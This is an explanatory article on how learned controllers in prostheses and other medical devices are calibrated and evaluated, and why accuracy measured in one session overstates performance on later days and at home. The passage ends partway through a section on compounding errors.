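# Test-session accuracy and field performance of learned controllers in safety-critical devices

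## How a learned controller works in a medical device

A learned controller is a model trained from data whose output drives an actuator, such as a motor, a pump or a stimulator. In medicine, such controllers move prosthetic hands and legs, and they let people with paralysis steer a cursor using recordings of their brain activity. Researchers usually report a controller's performance as accuracy, the share of recorded signals that the model labels correctly. They often measure it on data from the same session as the training examples. A model can score well on that test and still work poorly at home a week later, which matters because a wrong label can cause the device to make a movement, deliver a dose or give a shock.

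Researchers have studied this difference most closely in the muscle-controlled (myoelectric) prosthetic hand. After an amputation below the elbow, some of the muscles that moved the hand and wrist remain in the forearm and still contract when the person tries to close the missing hand. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of those contractions through electrodes on the skin. The controller has to infer from that activity which movement the person intends.

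### From muscle to motor

In *Assessing Functional Changes With the Integration of Wrist Flexion Into a Myoelectric Prosthesis*, Miller, Turner and colleagues (2026) fitted five people with a motorised hand and wrist. They published the settings, so this section can follow one signal through the device. Electrodes in the soft inner socket, which grips the residual forearm, record eight channels of EMG. The electronics amplify each channel, keep frequencies between 20 and 300 Hz and take 500 samples a second.

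The controller works on a short stretch of signal at a time, called the decision window. In this device, each window lasts 200 milliseconds, or 100 samples per channel, and a new one starts every 25 milliseconds. That makes 40 decisions a second, enough for the wearer to experience the movement as continuous. Because successive windows overlap by 175 milliseconds, a brief electrical disturbance, such as one from an electrode lifting off the skin, stays in the window for about eight decisions in a row, so mistakes can come in bursts. Longer windows give more accurate labels but later ones, and *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition for the Decoding of Hand Movements* puts the best range for this task at 150 to 250 milliseconds.

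Eight channels of 100 samples make 800 numbers, which the controller first condenses into features. Miller and colleagues used 32 features, four per channel. *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control* (Resnik, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists four common ones: the mean absolute value (how strong the signal is), the number of zero crossings and the number of changes in slope (both rough measures of the signal's frequency), and the waveform length (how far the trace travels up and down in total).

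A classifier then turns the 32 numbers into one of five classes: no movement, hand open, hand close, and rotation of the wrist in either direction. Miller and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, an old and cheap statistical method that runs comfortably on a small chip inside the prosthesis. For each class *k* it computes a score,

score(*k*) = μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ μₖ + log πₖ

where x is the feature vector of the current window, μₖ is the average feature vector of class *k* in the training data, Σ is a matrix describing how the features vary together, and πₖ is how common the class is assumed to be. The class with the highest score wins. Leaving πₖ aside, the window gets the label of the class whose average lies nearest, after an adjustment for how much each feature normally varies.

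The classifier always picks one of its trained classes, even when the signal resembles nothing in the training data. It can't be relied on to label an unfamiliar signal "no movement", because that is also a trained class, and its examples were all recorded from relaxed muscle. The basic method doesn't check for untrained movements, although the review *Real-Time EMG Based Pattern Recognition Control for Hand Prostheses* notes that researchers have studied ways to detect them.

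A neural network can replace both the features and the classifier. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) fed the raw window into a small convolutional network with 89,189 parameters. They kept the 200-millisecond window, the 25-millisecond step and a set of five classes, including no motion. Their participants had intact arms and moved a cursor on a screen, but the chain is otherwise the same.

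The class settles only the direction of movement. Speed comes from how hard the muscles are working. Hariri and colleagues add up the mean absolute value of all eight channels to get an intensity *m*, and convert it to a speed *s* between 0 and 1:

s = (m − low) / (high − low), cut off at 0 and 1

Each class has its own low and high thresholds, set 10% and 70% of the way up the range of intensities in the reference recordings for that movement. If someone's "hand close" contractions ranged from 10 to 110 units, the device would stay still up to 20, run at half speed at 50 and reach full speed at 80.

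The last component is the motor. The wrist motors that Miller and colleagues chose turn at up to 77 revolutions a minute without load, or about 12 degrees in the 25 milliseconds between two decisions, so a single wrong decision could be visible. To soften such errors, the controller applies a speed ramp. After a change of class, the speed starts low and increases only while the controller keeps choosing the same class. This also makes the wearer's intended movements start slightly sluggishly.

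Kevin Englehart and colleagues set the standard for this kind of continuous control in 2003, and commercial systems still used it two decades later, according to *A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development of EMG-Based Input in HCI* (2023). One limit is that the wearer has to make movements one at a time, such as turning the wrist and then opening the hand.

The older alternative, direct control, involves no learning. In the version that Resnik and colleagues used for comparison, one electrode sits over a muscle that drives the motor in one direction, and a second sits over a muscle that reverses it. When the signal from either muscle passes a threshold, the motor runs, and a stronger signal makes it run faster. Contracting both muscles together switches control between the hand and the wrist. A prosthetist sets the thresholds manually. In a learned controller, the corresponding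 numbers come from recordings of the user, so the controller depends heavily on the quality of those recordings.

### Calibration and the session

Calibration means fitting or tuning the model on labelled data from the person who will use it. The usual method is screen-guided training. A monitor or phone shows a movement, and the user attempts it with the missing hand, holds it, typically for three seconds, then rests before the next one. The computer labels everything it records during that time with the movement on the screen. Nobody checks that the muscles contracted correctly, so late reactions and half-hearted contractions are mislabelled in the training data.

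The amount of training data is small. Hariri and colleagues recorded six repetitions of each of five gestures and trained on at most five repetitions of each, or 75 seconds of signal. Cutting this signal into overlapping windows yields roughly 2,800 labelled examples, but they come from only 25 contractions, all made within a few minutes in a single posture. Resnik and colleagues tried to widen the sample. They started with the elbow bent at a right angle, then tested the controller with the arm raised and extended in various directions and recorded extra data wherever they saw obvious errors.

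*Prosthesis-Guided Training for Practical Use of Pattern Recognition Control of Prostheses* (Lock, Simon and colleagues, 2011) describes a training method that no longer needs a computer. The wearer holds down a button for two seconds, then makes matching contractions as the prosthesis moves through a fixed sequence. The process takes about a minute. Because the wearer gets no countdown, the controller first measures the signal at rest and uses it to set a threshold that separates real contractions from moments when the wearer had not yet reacted or had forgotten to follow.

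Each user has needed their own calibration because the same intention produces different signals in different people. Hariri and colleagues attribute these differences to muscle geometry, fat under the skin, the skin's electrical resistance, electrode placement and the way a person contracts their muscles. Amputation adds to the variation because injuries and surgery leave people with different remaining muscles.

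A single calibration seldom lasts. Lock and colleagues point out that sweat, fatigue, small changes in limb volume, a socket that shifts under load and a broken wire can all degrade control. The review *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition in Upper Limb Prostheses* (2018) adds arm posture and the user's own learning. Taking the prosthesis off and putting it on again can move every electrode at once, so it helps to count in sessions. A session is one continuous period of use or recording, from putting the sensors on to taking them off. Resnik and colleagues recalibrated at the start of every session, since a model carried over from an earlier one tends to lose accuracy.

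It is no longer clear whether a controller must be calibrated to each user. Hariri and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 306 people, then had sixteen new users try them without calibration, along with calibrated controllers for comparison. The new users were all able-bodied, and the researchers expect that people with a limb difference will probably still need some individual adaptation.

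### Labelling, acting and regulating

A classifier on its own only labels signals, so its mistakes on old EMG recordings don't move anything. In a prosthesis, a controller acts on the label by running a motor, which makes the wearer part of the system. If they see the hand begin to open when they wanted it to close, they change their contraction.

Devices that regulate a body variable get their feedback from the patient's body. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers these devices. It defines them as systems in which a sensor measures something in the body, an algorithm adjusts the delivery of a drug or of energy, and the next measurement feeds back into the algorithm. One of the FDA's examples is automated insulin delivery, which may operate while the patient is asleep. Engineers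 of insulin pumps use "closed loop" to mean a loop through the body, while prosthetics researchers use it to mean a loop through the user, who watches the device and responds.

The other devices that matter here differ in how much of the controller is learned:

- A brain-computer interface usually relies on a learned model, which researchers fit to the user's own neural recordings and which turns that activity into the movement of a cursor or a device.
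- A powered leg has to recognise whether its wearer is on level ground, stairs or a ramp, and researchers commonly train a classifier for this, as *Noninvasive Human-Prosthesis Interfaces for Locomotion Intent Recognition* describes, while engineers usually design the joint control within each mode by hand.
- An automated insulin pump adjusts delivery every 5 to 10 minutes from a glucose sensor, usually with one of three hand-designed types of control algorithm, according to Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*.
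- An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and advises or delivers a shock, traditionally by rules that engineers wrote, although researchers have also trained classifiers for the same decision.

There is no sharp line between learned and hand-designed controllers. Royston and colleagues describe two insulin systems: CamAPS FX, which adapts to its user's daily dose and mealtime patterns, and Control-IQ, which does no adaptive learning. The same task can also be done by either kind of controller. *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* describes a device that also has to recognise stairs and ramps, but does so with fuzzy rules and a state machine, which is a fixed set of modes with explicit conditions for switching between them.

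### The order of tests

In *Control within a virtual environment is correlated to functional outcomes when using a physical prosthesis*, Hargrove, Miller and colleagues (2018) gave nine people with above-elbow amputations four kinds of test. All nine had undergone surgery that reroutes the nerves of the missing hand to spare muscles, which gives the electrodes more muscle signals to detect.

An offline test scores the model on recorded data, so its output has no effect on the device or the user. Hargrove and colleagues recorded four repetitions of each movement to train the classifier, and after some practice on a screen they recorded four more to count its errors. Hariri and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, which stops a very common class from dominating the figure. Offline tests are quick and exactly repeatable, so a researcher can run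 fifty classifiers on one recording in an afternoon. They don't measure how the user responds to the model's mistakes, because the user never sees them.

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the device or a cursor, and the user or patient responds to it. Hargrove and colleagues showed each participant a virtual arm and a translucent target arm in another posture. The participant had 15 seconds to match the target to within 5 degrees at every joint and hold still for two seconds. Holding still is especially informative because the classifier must keep choosing "no movement" just after an effort. Hariri and colleagues asked people to steer a cursor to targets of various sizes and distances, with 8 seconds for each. Such tests add timing, overshoot and correction. They can also include the weight of the device, as in *Implications of EMG channel count*, where participants with amputations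 wore the real prosthesis with its motors off while they controlled a virtual one. For devices that regulate a body variable, the FDA also describes testing with mathematical models, in which a simulated patient can replace a person.

The next stage is supervised clinical use of the physical device. Hargrove and colleagues gave their participants about six hours of occupational therapy a day for three or four days, then had them move blocks and clothespins in timed tests and handle everyday objects. At this stage, the socket carries a load, the arm changes posture, and dropping an object affects the result. However, a therapist is present and can suggest a recalibration when control deteriorates.

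A device's field performance is how well it works outside the laboratory or clinic, without its developers present. At home, people put the device on without a therapist, get hot and tired, do things the trial protocol didn't cover, and sometimes don't wear the device at all. Hargrove and colleagues sent each participant home for at least six weeks with a device that had a button for recalibrating it. *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation in individuals with transradial amputation* describes a trial that asked participants for at least eight weeks of home use, averaging two hours a day. *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition* describes one that allowed up to twelve weeks, with monthly visits.

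Field performance is also the hardest to measure. The controller can log when it was switched on, how often the wearer recalibrated it and, as in *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees with Targeted Muscle Reinnervation*, which commands it sent to the motors. The logs don't record what the wearer meant to do, so researchers have no correct labels to compare the commands with and can't calculate accuracy for a day at home as they can for a recording with prompts. Hargrove and colleagues, like many others, brought their participants back to the laboratory after the home period and repeated the earlier tests. Scores from such a visit show how well people control the device in a supervised test after weeks of practice. Information about the weeks at home has to come from the logs and the wearers' own accounts.

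## In-session accuracy and what happens at the next session

Nobody can label the data from a day at home, so most published accuracies come from recordings. The meaning of such a figure depends on how the researcher split the recording into training and test data. In-session accuracy is accuracy on data held out from the same session that supplied the training data. The test examples are new to the model, but they come from the same electrodes in the same places on the same skin. The person is in the same posture, about as tired, and contracting their muscles the same way as a few minutes earlier. The model may depend on any of these conditions, and all of them can be different the next morning.

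Researchers divide their data in four common ways. The test gets harder as the two sets have less in common.

| What the researcher holds out | What the test data still share with the training data | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Many of the same raw samples, the session and the user | Can the model recognise a contraction when it has already seen part of it? |
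| Whole repetitions | The session and the user | Can it recognise a new contraction a few minutes later? |
| A whole session | The user | Will yesterday's calibration work today? |
| A whole user | Usually only the device and the set of movements | Will it work for someone who has never calibrated it? |

The most relevant test split matches how the device will be used, and it isn't always the hardest one. A prosthesis that its wearer calibrates never has to work for a stranger, so the relevant test is on a held-out session from the same wearer. Testing on held-out users is necessary for a wristband that has to work without calibration.

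*EgoMyo* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) compared three of these splits on one set of recordings. Fifty people pressed their bare hands against a flat sensor in 34 ways while a wristband recorded EMG, and they put the band on again for a second session. One of the models, vemg2pose, estimates hand shape from EMG alone. Its average error over the surface of the hand was 17.8 mm on held-out repetitions, 22.1 mm in the later session and 24.0 mm on new people. Most of the increase in error between held-out repetitions and new people was therefore already present when the same person put the band on again. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model could train on both sessions for the held-out repetitions test but only on the first for the later-session test.

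A model's accuracy on new people varies widely between datasets. In *EMGBench*, Yang, Soh and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on nine EMG datasets, leaving out one person at a time. Accuracy on the left-out person ranged from 11.2% to 77.7% across the datasets. The lowest figure came from people with forearm amputations, although the datasets also differ in their electrodes and number of gestures.

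### Windows that share samples

Splitting windows randomly between training and test sets gives the most inflated score because neighbouring windows overlap. If a window contains L samples and the next one starts s samples later, the two share a fraction (L − s)/L of their samples. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) recommends reporting this fraction next to every score from a random split. For the prosthesis in the previous section, which uses 200-millisecond windows and 25-millisecond steps, the fraction is 87.5%.

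Suppose a researcher puts 80% of those windows into the training set at random. The chance that both immediate neighbours of a test window are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have a near copy in the training set. A program that memorised the training data and looked up the closest match would do well on this test without learning anything about muscles.

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation* measures the effect of window overlap on sensor recordings, using windows of 700 samples. With a random split, raising the step between windows from 2 samples to 100 lowered the macro precision (the share of the model's labels that are right, averaged over the classes) by a median of 0.256. Longer steps also leave fewer training examples, which may explain part of the fall. *Too Good To Be True* (2023), a paper on recognising everyday activities from wearable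 sensors, describes the result of random splits as an illusion of perfect accuracy.

A simple way to keep overlapping EMG windows from appearing in both training and test data is to put all the windows from one repetition in the same set, as *A temporal-to-spatial deep convolutional neural network for classification of hand movements* (2020) does. Overlap within the test set still makes the score look more certain than it is. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that windows overlapping by 75% produce about four times as many test rows as windows without overlap, but not four times as many independent tests. This is true even when the test data come from people who were not in the training data.

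### Recognising the person or the moment

Training and test recordings that share no samples can still share something else that reveals the answer, such as the person recorded. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain this with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres a second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to who is ill in this group, and a model tested on people who were not in its training data classifies about half of them correctly. If each person contributes ten records and the researcher splits the records at random, the model scores 100%, because each speed identifies one person whose diagnosis is already in the training data.

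Saeb and colleagues then used real smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. When they split the records at random between training and testing, the error was about 2%, even with two people in the data. When they kept each person's records on one side of the split, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% as they added people and trained on more of them. They also checked 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. The median error was 5.6% in the 28 papers that split the data by record and 13.0% in those that split it by person.

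Two of the paper's reviewers published replies in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little objected that a different split only measures the problem, because the model still relies on the person's identity. He added that a model trained without a whole group of people may do badly because it lacks their data. He suggested running both splits and treating a large difference as a warning. Gaël Varoquaux agreed that a diagnostic test for new patients needs held-out patients, but said a model tuned to one person should be tested on that person's future measurements. Most myoelectric prostheses fit his second case. Their controllers are meant to be tuned to the wearer, so the held-out data should come from the next session.

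A model can also learn when a signal was recorded. The best-known dispute about this concerns electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people pictures from 40 categories and reported that a neural network could identify the category a person was looking at from the EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They showed the pictures in blocks, with all 50 pictures of one category in a row for half a second each, and put some pictures from every block into the training set and others into the test set.

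EEG drifts slowly, so each block can have its own electrical signature whatever is on the screen. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Training on the test set?* that this drift was enough to produce the result. The network still reached about 93% when they gave it a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial, which is too short for a brain response to unfold. Accuracy fell to chance when they tested on a person missing from the training data, though that is a harder task. It was also at chance in new recordings from one volunteer, with the categories in random order. Li and colleagues then gave all the pictures within each of these mixed blocks the same label, unrelated to what the pictures showed, and several classifiers scored close to 100%.

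*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) disputes the size of the effect. In its experiment, arbitrary block labels inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in Li and colleagues' work, and the paper argues that the correlations last for seconds rather than minutes. Block designs also have the advantage of strengthening the signal. However, a random stimulus order removes doubt about whether temporal correlations inflated the accuracy, and the original result did not hold when Li and colleagues recorded with one.

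Leakage doesn't always change accuracy much. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compares accuracy on pooled data with accuracy on a held-out session, run or block in three datasets and finds an average difference of only 0.016. Accuracy was between 0.25 and 0.33 either way, so the pooled results were too low to fall much.

Calibrating a prosthesis can have the same weakness as a block design. If the user records every repetition of "hand close" before starting on "hand open", any slow change in sweat or fatigue coincides with the change in labels. Mixing the order of the movements avoids this within a session, but it doesn't show how well the controller will work after the electrodes are removed and reattached.

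### Ten people and a second day

Researchers collected NinaPro DB6, a public dataset, to answer that question. Ten people with intact arms performed seven grasps, twelve times each per session, in two sessions a day for five days. In *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) used two sessions per person from different days, with the electrodes removed and reattached in between. They trained a model on most of the first session, then tested it on the remaining repetitions from that session and on all of the second.

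Odeyemi and Zhang compared two models. The first was linear discriminant analysis with a handful of simple features, fitted to each user, much like the classifier in the prosthesis described earlier. The second was a neural encoder with 3.3 million parameters. It processes each electrode's signal separately, adds the electrode's position on the forearm, and then combines the results to choose a grasp or rest. They had designed the encoder to transfer between users and electrode layouts, and they did not change it for this test.

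| Model | Macro-F1, same session | Macro-F1, later session | Per-window accuracy, same session | Per-window accuracy, later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural encoder | 0.978 | 0.688 | 0.847 | 0.550 |
| Per-user linear classifier | 0.861 | 0.540 | 0.630 | 0.437 |

For each class, F1 combines precision P (how many of the windows or repetitions with this label deserved it) and recall R (how many of those that deserved the label got it):

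F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, just as balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall. Odeyemi and Zhang calculated it after a vote that gave each repetition the most frequent label among its windows.

The encoder scores 0.978 when a majority vote across windows labels each grasp, and 0.847 when each window is scored separately. A four-second grasp contains about 25 windows of 300 milliseconds each, so if the model mislabels a few of them, the majority is still right and the score doesn't drop. A prosthesis can't wait four seconds for a vote, so per-window accuracy better reflects the commands its motors would receive. The encoder mislabelled 15% of windows in the first session and 45% in the later one.

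If 55% of windows in the later session were right and the wrong labels were spread randomly among the other seven classes, the right label would win nearly every vote. The actual voted score was 0.688, so the errors must cluster, with whole repetitions misclassified. Smoothing over a few windows can't correct an error that lasts for the whole grasp.

Odeyemi and Zhang conclude that the encoder lost less between sessions than the linear classifier. This is true of macro-F1, which fell by 0.290 for the encoder and 0.321 for the classifier. But per-window accuracy fell more for the encoder, by 0.297 compared with 0.193. The encoder is more accurate in both sessions, but these results don't establish which model is more stable.

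The averages also hide large differences between people. With the encoder, individual macro-F1 ranged from 0.941 to 1.000 in the first session and from 0.446 to 0.907 in the later one. The person who scored 0.907 had started at 0.969, while another fell from 1.000 to 0.563. A good score on the day of calibration therefore gave almost no indication of whose controller would still be usable later. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the split left only two or three repetitions of each grasp for the same-session test.

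In *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the same dataset with a different network. When they trained on seven sessions, accuracy was 85.6% on unseen data from those sessions and 56.7% on data from new sessions. Neither team tested anyone with an amputation or used its model's output to control anything.

### Why the signal changes

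The DB6 results don't show which difference between days matters most, because all the differences occur together. Researchers have studied some of them separately, often by imitating one in the laboratory.

The most obvious cause of lower accuracy at the next session is electrode shift. *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition in Upper Limb Prostheses* gives 1 cm as the largest shift that researchers expect in everyday use. Researchers simulate a shift by placing extra electrodes next to the original ones, training on the first set and testing on the second. The loss of accuracy depends on the electrode layout. In 1993, Hudgins and colleagues found that shifts of up to 2 cm hardly mattered with one electrode over the biceps and one over the triceps, which are large muscles and far apart. The forearm has many narrow muscles side by side, and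 most studies with more electrodes and more movements found a clear loss, of about 30% in one case.

Skin condition affects the electrical contact, which can change even while the device stays on. Sweat, dry skin or a drying layer of gel can make the same contraction look stronger or weaker, by amounts that differ between electrodes.

Limb position affects accuracy because muscles slide under the skin as the elbow bends or the forearm turns, and because the arm has to work against gravity in a different direction. If someone calibrates with an elbow on the table and then reaches for a high shelf, the reach adds muscle activity that was absent from the training data, even if they close the hand in the same way.

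Fatigue's effect on the signal is the best understood. During a long contraction, electrical impulses travel more slowly along the muscle fibres, the signal's amplitude rises, and its energy moves to lower frequencies. The average or median frequency can drop by more than half, according to the 2018 review. Among the features described in the previous section, the mean absolute value rises and the number of zero crossings usually falls. A controller that derives speed from amplitude would drive the motor faster than the wearer intended. In a test with four contractions, a classifier trained on rested muscles and tested on tired ones reached 85.6% accuracy, but only with the most robust of the feature sets compared.

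Users also change how they contract their muscles. Some discover that a firmer squeeze or a slight turn of the wrist gives better results, and they drift away from the contractions they recorded at calibration. Others forget how they made a particular movement. If the controller is later recalibrated, the user has to adapt again.

Implanted electrodes avoid sweat and badly seated sockets, but their recordings also drift. An electrode in the brain can move slightly relative to the cells around it, and tissue can grow around the electrode. Some neurons disappear from the recording and others appear, so a decoder fitted to last month's neurons gradually receives different inputs.

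### A new input or a new meaning

These causes can affect a model in two ways. Let x be the features of a window and y the movement that the user intends. The data that a controller encounters follow the joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), describes which signals occur. It changes when the user starts working overhead and produces patterns that were rare or absent at calibration. The old rule linking patterns to movements may still be correct, but the model has had too few examples to learn it for these patterns.

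The second factor, P(y | x), is the probability of each movement given a signal. If the electrodes rotate around the forearm by one position, a pattern that used to come from closing the hand might now come from bending the wrist. The model would then mislabel the pattern with high confidence because it resembles the training data. Yang and colleagues call this concept shift and list electrode placement and the electrical resistance of the skin among its causes. Refitting the socket once can change both factors.

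The distinction matters for any device that tries to correct itself. The device can measure how P(x) has changed from unlabelled signals alone, but to detect that a familiar pattern has acquired a new meaning, it also needs labels or a modelling assumption.

### The missing transitions

Many test sets also leave out the transitions between movements, which occur in every session. During a transition, the muscles pass through a state that belongs to neither movement. Windowing makes this worse because, with 200-millisecond windows taken every 25 milliseconds, about seven consecutive windows contain signal from both before and after the change, and their correct label is unclear.

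Researchers usually delete mixed windows, the ones that span a change of movement. Touko and colleagues report that earlier work on DB6 typically removes the periods around the start and end of each grasp, and they did the same to make their results comparable. This removes only a small part of a recording made up of four-second holds. However, someone washing dishes might change movement every second, and mixed windows would then make up nearly a fifth of what the controller has to label. DB6 also has a rest after every grasp, so it contains no direct changes from one grasp to another, even if researchers keep every window.

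*Analyzing the impact of class transitions* (2022) tests how much offline scores miss by leaving out transitions between contractions. The experiment used six common classifiers and recordings with continuous transitions between all pairs of seven contractions. The usual offline scores correlated with performance during steady contractions but not during transitions. Linear discriminant analysis consistently outperformed the other conventional classifiers in both conditions, although their usual offline scores were almost identical.

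Differences in scoring also explain why some published DB6 accuracies are in the 0.80s while Odeyemi and Zhang report 0.550. They note that the higher figures come from studies that used data from the new session, counted rest as a class or scored only the steady part of each grasp. Two published models that used no data from the new session reached 0.496 and 0.514 per window.

### More data and more calibration

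One remedy is to train on several sessions, so that the training data include some of the variation. Touko and colleagues tried two, three, five and seven sessions and found that accuracy on new sessions rose with the number used. Even with seven, which take three and a half days on the DB6 schedule, it reached only the 56.7% mentioned above. Few prosthesis users would accept that much recording for a controller that mislabels about two decisions in five.

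Recalibration addresses the change directly, but a quick one leaves most of the loss in place. Odeyemi and Zhang fine-tuned their encoder on one labelled repetition of each gesture from the new session, which takes about 25 seconds to record. Macro-F1 rose from 0.710 to 0.738, and with three repetitions it reached 0.739. (The starting point differs from 0.688 because they compared each method with its own baseline.) A complete recalibration should restore nearly the same-session score, but they consider it unrealistic to spend 20 minutes on one after every refitting.

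Touko and colleagues made better use of a few labels through meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to new sessions. For each training session, the program adapts the network to a few labelled examples, scores it on the remaining examples, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better. On a new session, accuracy passed 80% once the network had more than one example per gesture. With four labelled repetitions, too few to cover all seven grasps, accuracy was about ten points lower than with seven, which suggests that a short calibration should include every movement. These scores exclude rest and transitions, so they don't show that the method beats Odeyemi and Zhang's.

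A third approach is to train on so many people that individual calibration becomes unnecessary. Hariri and colleagues trained a network on 306 people, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 79.3% on recordings of 280 new people. Fine-tuning on one repetition per gesture from each new person raised this to 86.4%, and five repetitions raised it to 91.5%. Among their sixteen live participants, the best controller with calibration scored 90.6% offline and the best without it scored 73.1%, but participants did not reach more targets with the cursor when they used the calibrated controller.

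That offline comparison also favours calibration because the calibrated controllers were trained and tested in the same session. Hariri and colleagues add that the calibrated controllers' score of 90.6% is probably somewhat optimistic because the test repetition was also used to decide when to stop training. Without recalibration, that score would probably fall the next day. The uncalibrated model has no same-session advantage to lose, since its 73.1% already includes the effects of a new person and a new fitting of the armband. The researchers held only one session with each person, so they could not compare the two approaches on a second day.

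A technique that helps a model work for new people may not help it work on new days. Odeyemi and Zhang's encoder continually rescales each channel according to the signal so far, which had helped it transfer between users in their earlier work. When they removed this step, the loss between sessions barely changed, from 0.290 to 0.296.

### Adaptation without labels

A controller that could correct itself using data from ordinary use would be more convenient for the wearer. Odeyemi and Zhang tried five kinds of label-free adaptation, one of them in two versions.

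| Method | What it does | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | People who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | Gives the new session's features the old mean and spread | 0.688 | 0.717 | 10 of 10 |
| Alignment with self-training | Also matches each class and trains on the model's own labels | 0.691 | 0.713 | 9 of 10 |
| Entropy minimisation | Adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident | 0.680 | 0.696 | 8 of 10 |
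| Batch normalisation, one layer | Recalculates the averages stored in one late layer | 0.693 | 0.686 | 5 of 10 |
| Pseudo-labels | Trains on the model's most confident predictions | 0.688 | 0.675 | 2 of 10 |
| Batch normalisation, early layers | Recalculates the averages throughout the part that processes single electrodes | 0.676 | 0.034 | 0 of 10 |

Feature alignment works on the list of numbers that the encoder produces just before it chooses a class. For each number z, the method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ in the old session (A) and the new one (B), and then computes

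z′ = μ_A + σ_A · (z − μ_B) / σ_B

The part of the model that chooses the class does not change. For example, a single feature might have a value of 10 for "open" and 40 for "close", with the boundary at 25. If the two movements are equally common, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 15. The next day, drier skin halves every value, so "close" gives 20, which is on the "open" side of the boundary. The new mean is 12.5 and the new standard deviation is 7.5. Rescaling to the original mean and standard deviation turns 20 back into 40 and 5 back into 10.

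In the same example, the method fails if the wearer has only closed the hand so far that morning. The new mean is then 20, and the formula moves every "close" to 25, which is on the boundary. Alignment assumes that the person makes roughly the same mix of movements as before. This holds in DB6 because every session follows the same script, but it may not hold in daily life. The method would also miss two patterns that had swapped meanings, since the mean and spread would stay the same.

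Even under these favourable conditions, the average gain from alignment was 0.029, a tenth of what the encoder had lost between sessions. Individual gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.081. The average gain was about the same as that from one labelled repetition, so alignment can replace a short calibration but not a full one.

The methods that trained the model on its own predictions were less reliable. Only about 67% of the pseudo-labels were correct, so training on them reinforced the mistakes. Entropy minimisation made the model give the same prediction every time until Odeyemi and Zhang added a term that rewards variety.

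The collapse to 0.034 came from a standard technique, which replaces the batch-normalisation statistics stored during training with values from the new session. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation, so the new values should cancel a simple change of scale. In this encoder, however, the early layers process one electrode at a time with shared weights, so the new statistics mix all the electrodes, strong and weak. Odeyemi and Zhang argue that this destroyed the differences that the later layers depend on. Every person's signals ended up in a single class. With eight equally common classes, always giving the same answer produces a macro-F1 of about 0.03, which fits the result. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same layers presumably mixed the electrodes during training too, and no experiment isolates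 the cause.

In a more conventional network, the same idea worked. Touko and colleagues blended the old and new averages instead of replacing one with the other:

μ_used = (1 − α) · μ_old + α · μ_new

The layer keeps its old mean and standard deviation when α is 0 and uses only the new session's when α is 1. After only two or four gesture repetitions, a high α could make the model worse, because so few movements give a poor estimate of the mean. After fourteen repetitions, accuracy recovered to about 69%. The method therefore increases α as data arrive. A more elaborate method, which matches the whole feature distribution, gained about 13 points from as little as a tenth of a repetition.

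With both methods, a model that had adapted to one session did worse on the others, so a controller that keeps its corrections overnight might be less accurate at the start of the next day. To avoid this, the controller could return to its original settings each time the wearer puts the device on. It could also store a small sample of the old training data and rehearse it during adaptation, which Touko and colleagues found removed the loss. In either case, the wearer is using a controller that differs from the one the manufacturer tested, which complicates its approval.

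## Why higher offline accuracy may not give better control

Every accuracy in the previous section came from a recording, which does not change in response to the model's output. In a working prosthesis, the wearer reacts to a wrong label, so the controller's output affects the signals it must label next.

Suppose the wearer tries to close the hand and it starts to open. The wearer will naturally tend to squeeze harder. If the classifier labels the hard squeeze correctly, the hand reverses and the mistake lasts only a fraction of a second. But if all the calibration contractions were moderate, the hard squeeze may resemble the training data even less than the original signal did, and the classifier may mislabel it too. The wearer then tenses the whole forearm, which moves the signal even further from the training data. An offline test doesn't measure whether the wearer's reactions to errors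 correct them or make them worse.

### How one error can cost the whole run

The standard mathematical result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from a model's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. In a racing game they used as a test case, if the car drifts slightly off the expert's line, the next image of the road may be unlike any in the expert's recordings, so the model is more likely to steer badly again.

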